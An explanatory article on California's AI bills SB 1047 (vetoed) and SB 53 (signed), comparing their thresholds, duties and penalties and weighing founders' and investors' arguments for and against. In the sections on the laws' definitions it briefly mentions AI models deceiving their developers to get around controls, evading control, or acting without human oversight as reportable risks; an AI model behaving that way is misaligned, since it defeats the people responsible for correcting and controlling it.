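# How technology founders and investors divided over California's SB 1047 and SB 53

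## What would SB 1047 have required, and what does SB 53 require?

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills on catastrophic risks from frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which companies train with very large amounts of computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. SB 1047 would have legally required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing mass casualties or harm on a similar scale. SB 53 mostly requires them to publish what they are doing about such risks and to report serious incidents.

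Both bills came from Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represents San Francisco in the state Senate. Opponents of SB 1047 included Y Combinator, a San Francisco programme that gives startups money and training in return for a share of the company, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. Other founders and investors wanted Newsom to sign it. Wiener amended SB 1047 repeatedly over seven months, so it matters which version a given critic or supporter was responding to.

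### Which models SB 1047 covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that reached the governor, covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in total and cost more than $100 million at average cloud computing prices. Lower thresholds applied to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and legally become its developer. A startup that spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would not have been a developer under the bill.

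The duties of the company that trained the original model extended to covered derivatives. These included plain copies of the model, copies combined with other software, and fine-tuned versions that cost more than $10 million but stayed below the 3 × 10^25 threshold. A company that publishes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, would therefore have had some responsibility for what strangers did with the copies. Startups that build on such models cared a great deal about how far that responsibility went.

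Starting in 2027, SB 1047 would have let California's Government Operations Agency change the computing thresholds by regulation. The agency could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation, so a model that cost less than $100 million to train from scratch would have stayed outside the law.

### What developers would have had to do

The duties all concerned "critical harm", which the bill defined as any of the following:

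- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same scale of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight, where the conduct would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also did not cover biased hiring software, deepfakes or most of the other things people complain about in AI, unless the harm reached this scale.

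Before training began, SB 1047 would have required a developer to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The company would have had to publish a redacted copy and give the Attorney General the full one on request. The shutdown requirement covered only training runs and the models and copies that the developer controlled, so a company that had released a model's weights would not have needed a way to switch off copies on other people's computers.

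Before releasing a model, the developer would also have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. SB 1047's central prohibition would have barred commercial or public release if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. SB 53 has no real counterpart to this provision, which would have allowed the Attorney General to ask a court whether a company should have released a model at all.

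Starting in 2026, developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. An incident that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm would have qualified even if nobody was hurt, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model acting without a user's request.

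The bill would have barred retaliation against employees who took concerns about such risks to the Attorney General or the state's Labor Commissioner, and against contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on those risks and did the same. This protection would have applied even if the dangerous model was too small for the bill's other rules to cover. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check the identity of customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. The bill also planned a public cloud computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and others without access to machines on this scale, but creating it depended on later funding from the Legislature.

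The Attorney General would have enforced SB 1047. A violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, could have brought a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million line, those maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million. Paperwork violations that endangered nobody would not have drawn this fine, but the Attorney General could still have sought a court order. Courts could also have awarded damages, including punitive damages, and developers could not have used contracts to shift liability to their customers.

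### The August amendments and the veto

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May. The largest changes came in August, while the bill was in the Assembly, California's lower house. They were a response to industry criticism, including proposals from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Bill Texts* (2024), from the state legislation tracker LegiScan, lists new versions dated 19 and 22 August.

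Earlier drafts required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The final text kept a signed statement but dropped the perjury penalty. The amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division, a new state office to oversee these models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version, already describes "a state entity to oversee the development of these models". In place of the division, the August text gave rule-making to the existing Government Operations Agency and set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's rules.

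The amended bill also changed the legal standard. Developers originally had to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose the risks in question, which sounded to critics like a guarantee. The amended bill required reasonable care, the ordinary negligence standard, which means doing what a sensible company would do in the same position. A court could consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. Supporters argued that negligence law already held AI developers to this standard. Critics thought it still asked too much of developers when nobody could foresee how a model would be used.

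The Assembly passed the softened bill on 28 August by 48–16 (the roll call in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) confirms the 48 ayes), and the Senate accepted the amendments the next day by 30–9. Only one senator had voted no in May, before the bill was amended to address opponents' concerns. The rise in no votes is more likely explained by the campaign against the bill, which had grown much larger over the summer, than by the changes to the text.

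Newsom received the bill on 9 September and took almost three weeks to decide. He told an audience at Dreamforce, a technology conference in San Francisco, that it had "created its own weather system", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. The *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) from the Office of the Governor of California opens with a short summary of the bill, which describes the Board of Frontier Models as a body that would oversee the development of the models. This overstates the board's role, since its main power was to approve another agency's regulations. Newsom then wrote that California is home to "32 of the world's 50 leading" AI companies.

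Newsom's central objection was that the bill sorted models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous, and that a law about large ones could give the public a "false sense of security" (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large one, the Los Angeles Times reported. He added that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence" (The Decoder, *Newsom rejects California's AI bill, says it gives false sense of security*).

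The objection that small models are just as dangerous implies that the bill was too narrow, while the objection that it burdened harmless uses of large models implies that it was too broad. The two are compatible only if the state should regulate what people use AI for rather than how big the model is. That is a reasonable position, and many of the bill's critics held it. But SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, still regulates models by size, using the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047.

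The Legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The bill's 30 votes in the Senate would have been enough, but its 48 in the Assembly were six short of the 54 required. Lawmakers let the 30 November deadline pass without an override.

### The Working Group and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted outside experts to help the state work out better rules. They became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. The group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), on 17 June.

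The report took no side on any bill. Its motto was "trust but verify", which in practice meant letting companies manage their own risks while giving outsiders the means to check that they did. The report also acknowledged the danger. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes a passage from it on how the evidence about weapons risks and loss of control had grown since the March draft. Wiener now had a document from the governor's own experts, with an opponent of SB 1047 among its leaders, that supported a good part of what he wanted.

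He had introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, while the group was still at work. In May the Senate voted 37–0 for an early version that differed from the final law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis from September, describes the bill as an attempt to implement the Working Group's recommendations and lists more than a dozen ways lawmakers had narrowed it in response to opposition. They had dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million. The Assembly passed this text on 12 September, with 59 votes in favour according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The Senate then agreed by 29–8, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records.

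The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and other modifications by the same developer. The definition does not depend on training cost. Most of the law applies only to "large frontier developers", which are those that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

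Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, whether outsiders check its assessments and how it protects the weights. The state does not prescribe the answers, so a company with weak standards meets this requirement if it publishes them honestly and follows them.

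SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. SB 53 defines these incidents much more narrowly than SB 1047 did. Stolen weights, for example, count only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. But a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls even if no one is hurt, provided the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

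SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can sue an employer that retaliates. The bill also keeps CalCompute, again without funding it.

SB 53 as signed caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can seek them, and they apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model also has duties to publish and report, but the law sets no such fine for breaching them. Some accounts, such as the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, still give fines of up to $10 million for repeated violations, which was the maximum in an earlier draft.

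SB 53 does not create any new liability for harm that a model causes, as Senator Scott Wiener's office said explicitly before the signing. Victims can still sue under existing law. Both bills deferred to federal law where it pre-empts, or overrides, state law. SB 53 also lets companies meet its incident-reporting duty through an equivalent federal scheme, if the Office of Emergency Services approves one.

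SB 1047 would have judged a company's conduct against an outside standard of care, whereas SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, mainly holds a company to its own published promises. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53, which is accurate but understates this difference.

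| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost; fine-tuners of covered models at 3 × 10^25 operations or more and above $10 million; operators of large computing clusters | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million |
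| **Duties** | Safety and security protocol, shutdown ability, testing and safeguards, no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm, incident reports within 72 hours, whistleblower protection | Published safety framework and compliance with it, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days (24 hours if life is in imminent danger), whistleblower protection |
| **Liability** | Attorney General could sue over breaches, including failure to take reasonable care, and recover damages | No new liability for harms; existing law still applies |
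| **Audits** | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None required; the framework must describe the company's use of outside assessors |
| **Penalties** | For violations that cause harm or imminent danger: up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then up to 30% | Up to $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers only |

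## Why did Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz and many founders oppose SB 1047?

Startup investors opposed SB 1047 mainly because they thought it would hurt young companies, even though Wiener had aimed it at developers that spend more than $100 million on a single model. They argued that developers could go to prison, that the thresholds would not exempt startups, and that companies would stop publishing open-weight models. They also argued that the law should punish misuse instead of regulating models, and that AI companies would leave California. Y Combinator's version of the prison claim was false. The open-weight argument was much stronger, and the investors read a few details of the bill more accurately than its author did.

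### The campaign from June to August 2024

The investors' public campaign intensified about a month after the Senate vote. On 19 June, Andreessen Horowitz published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview with Anjney Midha, one of its general partners. Midha (2024) complained that the bill had "blindsided" founders and asked people to read it, call their Assembly member and post about it online.

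Two days later Y Combinator sent a letter to the chairs of two Assembly committees. Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* counted more than 140 startup founders among the signers, and The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) more than 130. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* counted over 140 companies, not founders. Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, told Politico that the letter "bubbled up from our community of founders in less than 48 hours" and represented "Little Tech", the name Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz use for startups as opposed to the largest technology companies. LegiScan lists a new version of the bill dated 20 June, the day before the letter came out, so the signers can hardly have had time to study it.

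Andreessen Horowitz also released an open letter in late June, predicting that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment and small business (Fortune, 2024). Wiener answered both firms on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). He went through their claims one by one and complained that neither firm had sent him a detailed proposal, although he had first approached Y Combinator in 2023.

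Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the most careful statement of the opposing case in a reply sent on 2 August and signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. The National Venture Capital Association, or NVCA (2024), the trade body for venture capital firms, and Engine (2024), a non-profit that lobbies for startups, followed with separate letters on 6 August.

In much of its letter, NVCA criticizes an earlier draft of SB 1047. It quotes a duty to rule out any "hazardous capability" and places the proposed Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology. Both details come from the spring text, which LegiPlex preserves. By 18 June, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee was describing a version that put the division in a different agency. NVCA's opening complaint, about "severe unintended consequences that could stifle innovation, harm California's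 economy", also appears almost word for word in a coalition letter that Geek News Central's *‘Little Tech’ Brings A Big Flex To Sacramento* (2024) reproduced in June. NVCA probably reused an old template without checking it against the new text.

### The prison claim

Y Combinator wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024). The claim rested on a provision in the summer text, in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, that required developers to certify their compliance to the Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury.

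Wiener replied that an honest mistake is not perjury, which requires knowingly making a false statement. Y Combinator's version omitted this requirement. An officer who certified that the company's tests had found no serious danger would not have committed a crime if a user later found one, but would have if the officer had hidden a failed test.

In August, Andreessen Horowitz made a better argument about the certificate, which had to cover the "nature and magnitude" of harms that a model might reasonably cause and the risk that the company's precautions would be insufficient. These are judgements, and an officer might worry that a prosecutor would later treat a bad judgement as a lie. The firm predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every danger they could think of, which would make the certificates expensive and uninformative. It cited research on financial disclosure that found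 a similar effect.

*California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, an essay from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, makes a similar argument. It argues that the duties are too vague for anyone to swear to under threat of perjury, because experts may disagree about what protection is "appropriate". But the essay also suggests that developers could rely on expert advice to show that they did not intend to lie, which concedes Wiener's main point.

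Opponents could cite one official document on the bill's criminal penalty. From the New World's *Block SB 1047* quotes a Senate Appropriations Committee estimate that more perjury cases could cost counties "hundreds of thousands of dollars" in incarceration. The estimate shows that the state took the penalty seriously, but it doesn't support the idea that failing to foresee misuse was a crime.

In August, Wiener removed the perjury penalty, the one provision that Andreessen Horowitz's letter had expressly asked him to "seriously reconsider". Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the amended text created no new criminal liability and left false statements to be handled under existing law on documents submitted to public agencies.

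### Startups and the thresholds

Y Combinator warned in a letter that courts could apply the bill to "even pedestrian software", such as Google's search algorithm. Wiener answered, correctly, that the bill defined AI broadly but set narrow thresholds. Andreessen Horowitz later objected that the bill did not define words such as "outputs" and "environments", but that matters little because software also had to cost $100 million to train before the bill would cover it.

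Midha worried instead that small models would soon match the abilities of today's largest ones, so the threshold would "quickly expand" to cover them. The effect would be the opposite, because a company that can build an equally capable model with less computing power is more likely to stay below a threshold based on computing power. His argument made sense against earlier wording that also covered models of "similar performance", as AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* describes it. But the version of the bill described in the committee analysis published the day before Midha's interview already covered only models that passed both the computing and the cost threshold.

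He also asked whether the $100 million should include salaries, data or earlier training runs. The same analysis specified the average market price of cloud computing, which rules out salaries and data, but it did not clearly settle whether a developer should include failed or preliminary runs in the total.

Andreessen Horowitz then claimed in August that training costs at early-stage startups "routinely exceed" $100 million. It cited the many startups, including several it had funded, that had raised more than that to pay for training. But the bill counted only the computing cost of a single model, and a company may spend the money it raises on several models and on staff, over several years. The bill would have covered some startups, but a company that can spend $100 million on computing power for one model can also afford a compliance lawyer.

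The firm made a more basic error in counting affected models by using a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which applied only to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered, not to training one from scratch. The firm named Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1-405B, and probably GPT-4, as models already above that threshold, and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year.

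The letter also compared the thresholds with export controls from the 1990s, which restricted supercomputers slower than a modern phone. Those controls measured operations per second, whereas SB 1047 counted all the operations in a training run. An iPhone 14, at the speed the letter gives, would need about 200,000 years to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. The comparison does support the weaker point that a fixed threshold goes out of date. But falling prices would have helped startups, since a training run that became cheaper than $100 million would no longer have been covered by the bill.

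Engine accepted that Wiener's thresholds covered only a handful of companies at the time, but worried that regulators could change them later. Regulators could keep raising the computing threshold to follow the largest models, or lower it because small models had become more powerful, and Engine thought either choice seemed arbitrary. The August amendments partly addressed this with the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, but regulators could still adjust the computing thresholds.

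Midha called the bill "blatant regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out smaller rivals. Audits and legal advice do cost a small company proportionally more. But Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* pointed out that none of the largest technology companies had publicly supported the bill, and many opposed it. This makes it hard to believe that the big companies were behind the bill, though it doesn't completely refute Midha, because a company can dislike a law that also handicaps its competitors.

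### Two startups and one open-weight model

An example helps separate the direct effects on startups from the indirect ones. Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing power to train a model and publishes the weights. Startup A spends $2 million fine-tuning it to read medical records, and Startup B spends $12 million turning it into a coding assistant. Assume computing power costs $1 million per 10^24 operations, the price at which the bill's two main thresholds coincide.

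The California Legislature's final text would have applied as follows. The last row shows what happens to Startup B if computing power becomes much cheaper.

| | Computing power | Status | Duties under SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original company | $150 million, 1.5 × 10^26 operations | Developer | All of them, including reasonable care over covered derivatives |
| Startup A | $2 million, 2 × 10^24 operations | Not a developer | None |
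| Startup B | $12 million, 1.2 × 10^25 operations | Not a developer; its model is a covered derivative | None; the original company must take reasonable care over B's version |
| Startup B, at $400,000 per 10^24 operations | $12 million, 3 × 10^25 operations | Developer of a new covered model | All of them, for its own model |

To count as a developer, B had to spend more than $10 million on fine-tuning and use at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* and JD Supra's *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047*. Calvin's overview mentions only the dollar figure. At the assumed price, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost $30 million.

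Startup A's fine-tuning cost too little to make its version a covered derivative on that basis alone, but copies "combined with other software" also counted, and almost any product A might sell would fit that description. The original company would be wise to assume that it was responsible for A's version too. A would have no obligations to the state, whether or not its version was covered.

If B did become a developer, its maximum fine for a first harmful violation would be $1.2 million if a court counted only B's own spending. The text doesn't specify whether the $150 million spent on the original training would also count. If it did, the maximum would be about $16 million.

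The July text would not have made A or B a developer either, because it already set a fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way will be subject to the law", and quoted this threshold in its next paragraph. The $10 million minimum added in August would have mattered only if computing power became much cheaper or the state lowered the computing threshold.

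Suppose the original company decides, because of its own liability, not to publish the weights of its next model. A and B can keep using the old one, but it will fall behind. To use the new one, they must pay the company's prices and accept its limits on modification. They cannot realistically build a replacement, since A's budget is about 1 per cent of what the original model cost and B's is 8 per cent. They could fall back on a smaller open-weight model if someone publishes a good one.

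Engine's main argument was that open models spare startups the most expensive part of development, and that competition between model developers keeps down the price of closed models. Wiener usually replied that the bill did not cover startups. That does not answer the argument, because a startup can lose its most important supplier without having any legal duties of its own.

### Would the bill have ended open-weight releases?

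The example depends on whether developers would have stopped publishing weights. Y Combinator thought they would, and wrote that the shutdown and safety testing requirements "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". A company cannot switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded, so if the law required this, no covered model could be open.

Wiener replied that the shutdown duty applied only to models within the developer's control, and said he had recently amended the bill to make this "crystal clear". Andreessen Horowitz checked the text and disagreed. In the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the shutdown definition included the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and derivatives "controlled by a developer", so the control condition applied only to derivatives.

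The firm was right about the wording, but Wiener's reading was also reasonable because the bill treated even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the condition about control arguably applied to copies on strangers' computers. Still, a company deciding whether to publish a model worth $100 million would not want to rely on a debatable interpretation. The final text removed the problem by applying the condition to the covered model as well.

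Andreessen Horowitz also objected to what it called the "kill switch". It argued that hackers might exploit it, and that developers would have to build it before training, when they could not yet know whether the bill would cover the model. The second objection is weak, because developers would know in advance if they were going to spend $100 million on computing power. The firm also feared that the Attorney General could get a court to order a "full shutdown" or the deletion of a model, which would suddenly cut off every startup that relied on it. These objections concerned the July version of the bill, which the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) also reviewed. In August, Wiener removed the explicit mention of shutdown and deletion, though courts could still have issued injunctions.

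Responsibility for other people's modifications was a harder problem. Midha compared it to holding a carmaker liable for "every accident caused by a driver who's modified their car". But carmakers are also liable for dangerous defects and must meet safety standards, so the analogy supports his argument less than he thought. He also claimed that developers would have to prove that their models could not possibly be misused. The July text required only "reasonable assurance", and specified that this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty".

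The August amendments narrowed this responsibility further. A developer would be liable only if its model had caused or "materially enabled" the harm. In Calvin's example, if a criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer would not be responsible. The amendments also replaced the "reasonable assurance" standard with "reasonable care".

But for a company that wanted to publish a model's weights, reasonable care would probably have meant keeping them private if testing showed that the model could help someone cause mass casualties. *Blenders Versus Bombs*, another DeepLearning.AI essay, points out that there was no known defence against users who fine-tune a model to remove its safety training. A company that sells access to a closed model can monitor customers and block them, but one that publishes weights has to decide once, before it knows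 who will download them.

Supporters of the bill would say that this is the right result. A developer could have legally published the weights of a model that testing showed to be harmless. So "de facto ban" was an exaggeration, but the bill would have discouraged publication in doubtful cases, and the August amendments did not change that. The effect would also have been delayed, since according to the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, no openly available model had yet reached 10^26 operations. The group feared that the bill would keep open models at their 2024 level while closed ones improved.

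Wiener also pointed to an advisory council on open source and a seat reserved for the open-source community on the board overseeing the Frontier Model Division. Neither satisfied Andreessen Horowitz, which clearly wanted an exemption. A board seat was a poor substitute for one, and because the bill set minimum duties for all covered models, guidance written for open models could add to those duties but not reduce them.

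### Should the law regulate uses instead of models?

Y Combinator wrote that responsibility for misuse should rest "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them". Midha went further: "There should be zero liability at the model layer." *Blenders Versus Bombs* gives the fullest version of the reasoning. It compares a model to an electric motor, which can power a blender or a weapon, and nobody can tell which by inspecting the motor. On this view, safety is a property of applications, so regulators should judge those.

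Andreessen Horowitz added that federal law already makes it a crime to build a bioweapon or carry out a large cyberattack, so it saw little benefit in another law aimed at AI developers. It also argued that American technology companies had succeeded because the government let them research and publish freely, and regulated products only once they reached consumers. NVCA and Engine likewise wanted rules for high-risk applications.

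Wiener replied that developers of every size could already be sued under ordinary tort law, the law of compensation for harm, if their models contributed to an injury. This is a good answer to Midha, because the zero liability he presented as common sense would have given developers more protection than they had. Andreessen Horowitz countered that software contracts often prevent customers from suing over financial losses. That is true, but it has little to do with mass casualties, since most victims of a biological attack would have no contract with the developer and their losses would not be only financial.

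Wiener wrongly told the firms that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The July version of the bill allowed penalties before any harm, which is why the August amendments had to limit them, as Tech Policy Press records. Even the final text allowed penalties for an imminent threat to public safety, and injunctions without such a threat. Andreessen Horowitz had good reason to insist that SB 1047 created new civil liability.

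The disagreement is mainly about whether the law should require developers to act before a model is misused or punish the people who misuse it afterwards. Criminal law works well when the threat of punishment deters people and the harm is small enough to compensate. But punishment is unlikely to deter someone who is willing to die in an attack, and no criminal could pay for $500 million of damage. The developer is often the only party that can test a model before anyone misuses it. Wiener complained that neither Y Combinator nor Andreessen Horowitz had explained how else the state should reduce this risk.

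Midha wanted more money for defensive AI and tougher enforcement against malicious users. He saw AI models as neutral tools, like databases, and thought attackers might work faster with them but would still use familiar methods such as fraudulent emails and deepfakes. If he is right, rules on models would prevent little harm. But punishing malicious users afterwards is inadequate if a model can give a novice the abilities of a weapons expert. The argument for regulating uses instead of models is therefore persuasive mostly to people who already think the catastrophic risks are remote.

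### Would AI companies have left California?

Y Combinator claimed that companies outside California would be "free from this burden", which would give developers a "massive incentive" to leave. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. The Nation (2024) made the same point. A company could avoid the bill only by giving up its customers in California, then the world's fifth-largest economy.

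Andreessen Horowitz correctly responded that the bill was not limited to developers doing business in California, and the final definition of a developer did not include that condition either. But the firm made two inconsistent arguments, that the bill unconstitutionally regulated companies with no connection to California and that companies could avoid it by moving elsewhere. Moving a headquarters to Texas would not help, whether the law applied to developers everywhere or courts limited it to companies doing business in California.

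The evidence for an exodus from California was thin. The firm cited rankings that placed the state ninth for new technology businesses in 2023, and noted that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs. It also listed companies that had moved their headquarters or built large sites elsewhere. This evidence covers the technology industry in general. According to NVCA's own letter, more than 850 Californian AI startups had raised $31 billion in 2024 alone, despite the regulation that investors complained about.

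Europe was a more relevant example, because Apple and Meta had recently said they would hold back some AI products there over EU rules. This suggests that a company might delay or withhold a model in California, which would hurt local customers and startups. That harm would be different from losing the companies themselves, and it would be much less likely than in Europe because so many AI developers and their employees live in California.

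NVCA and Engine also objected to a "patchwork" of different state laws. Engine said that startups find a national standard clearer and easier to follow. No amendment to a California bill could fully prevent states from passing different laws, although the final text did require developers to consider guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that was working on tests for large models. SB 1047 alone would not have created a patchwork for startups below its thresholds, because it did not apply to them. They had more reason to fear that other states would copy it with lower thresholds.

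### The opposition after the August amendments

The amendments answered several specific complaints besides those about perjury and the Frontier Model Division. Engine had objected that certifying a model's safety before training was "guesswork at best". Under the amended bill, developers would have had to record specific tests before release, when there was a model to test. Wiener also dropped a rule on uniform pricing that had worried startups, and the final text protected safety protocols and audit reports from public records requests, which addressed another of Andreessen Horowitz's concerns.

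The venture capital lobby still opposed the amended bill. In a second letter on 12 September, NVCA (2024) asked Newsom for a veto. The letter no longer mentioned prison or kill switches, but it repeated the warnings about compliance costs, liability, inconsistent rules and investment moving elsewhere. *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, also criticized the amended text for leaving developers unsure which models it covered, and called the harms in question "theoretical". A separate *Open Letter* was still collecting signatures for a veto in mid-September.

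Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, written by a supporter of the bill, claims that no opponents ever changed their minds or admitted a mistake. The claim is too sweeping to take literally, but the veto letters are consistent with it.

It would be unfair to call all the objections a pretence, because the investors had never promised to support the bill in return for particular changes. Midha had said in June that the "fundamental flaw" was regulating models at all, and he thought even a $100 million threshold had the same flaw. Wiener could remove the perjury clause and protect small fine-tuners, but he could not satisfy someone who wanted zero liability for model developers without giving up the bill.

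## Which founders, investors and lab employees supported SB 1047?

Few startups and hardly any investors publicly supported SB 1047. The advocacy groups that sponsored the bill named three startups (Notion, Imbue and Magic) and no venture capital firms in their coalition. The founders Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin also spoke in its favour. The largest group of supporters inside the industry was just over a hundred current and former employees of AI companies, 37 of whom worked for companies that opposed the bill.

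### Notion's case for regulating models

Notion, a San Francisco company whose productivity software has over 100 million users, explained its support more fully than any other startup. On 16 August, its cofounder Simon Last signed a letter of support to Newsom and the leaders of both houses. Notion (2024) called AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks "urgent challenges" and argued that companies building the largest models should have to test for such dangers before release.

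In its letter, Notion rejected the idea that the state should regulate only harmful uses of AI. Using AI to commit a crime is already illegal, so Notion saw no benefit in a second law against it. It compared critics of the bill to people who think background checks on gun buyers are unnecessary because murder is illegal. The comparison is imperfect, because a background check screens the customer, while SB 1047 would mostly have required developers to test the product. But a company that publishes a model's weights can't screen who uses it, so testing the model is the only check left.

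Notion's point about application developers was a stronger argument against the Little Tech position. If the law places no safety duties on the company that trained a model, the startup that builds on it may have to make sure the product is safe, which Notion called "an unrealistic and crippling burden". Notion can test whether its software summarises a meeting correctly, but it would need to hire biologists to find out whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen, and it could not retrain the model if it did. The model's developer can run that test once for all its customers.

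This argument is a good reply to NVCA and Engine, which wanted rules for high-risk applications. It is a weaker reply to Midha, who wanted tougher enforcement against malicious users and would not have made Notion responsible either.

Notion also had a commercial reason to support the bill. It thought a disaster caused by one AI product would destroy customers' trust in all the others and might provoke "knee-jerk overregulation". A company that sells AI features to the public therefore gains if its suppliers are careful, and SB 1047 would have made the suppliers pay for the testing. Notion wrote that it "would not face any new burdens" and was not worried about indirect effects through the companies it worked with.

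Notion therefore risked little by endorsing the bill, which limits what we can infer about other startups from its letter. Notion denied that the bill would ban open models, but wrote that a developer who could not offer reasonable assurance of a model's safety should not release it, whether open or closed. So Notion was willing to accept some of the loss of open-weight models that Engine feared. A large software company that can pay for access to closed models can accept that loss more easily than a startup with a $2 million budget.

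Some of the letter's legal claims were too confident. Notion accused opponents of "misleading their readers" about the shutdown requirement, although Andreessen Horowitz had found a real ambiguity in the July wording. Notion's defense of the computing threshold was stronger, because the computing power used in training had been a good predictor of a model's abilities. Notion conceded that the models of 2024 did not have the dangerous capabilities in question, but argued that the most powerful ones were showing warning signs and that the next generation would very likely pass 10^26 operations, so developers should start testing then. This argument for precaution would not have satisfied a governor who wanted regulation to follow empirical evidence.

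Notion also evidently supported the bill before Wiener softened it. Its letter refers to "reasonable assurance", the standard that the August amendments removed before the bill reached Newsom.

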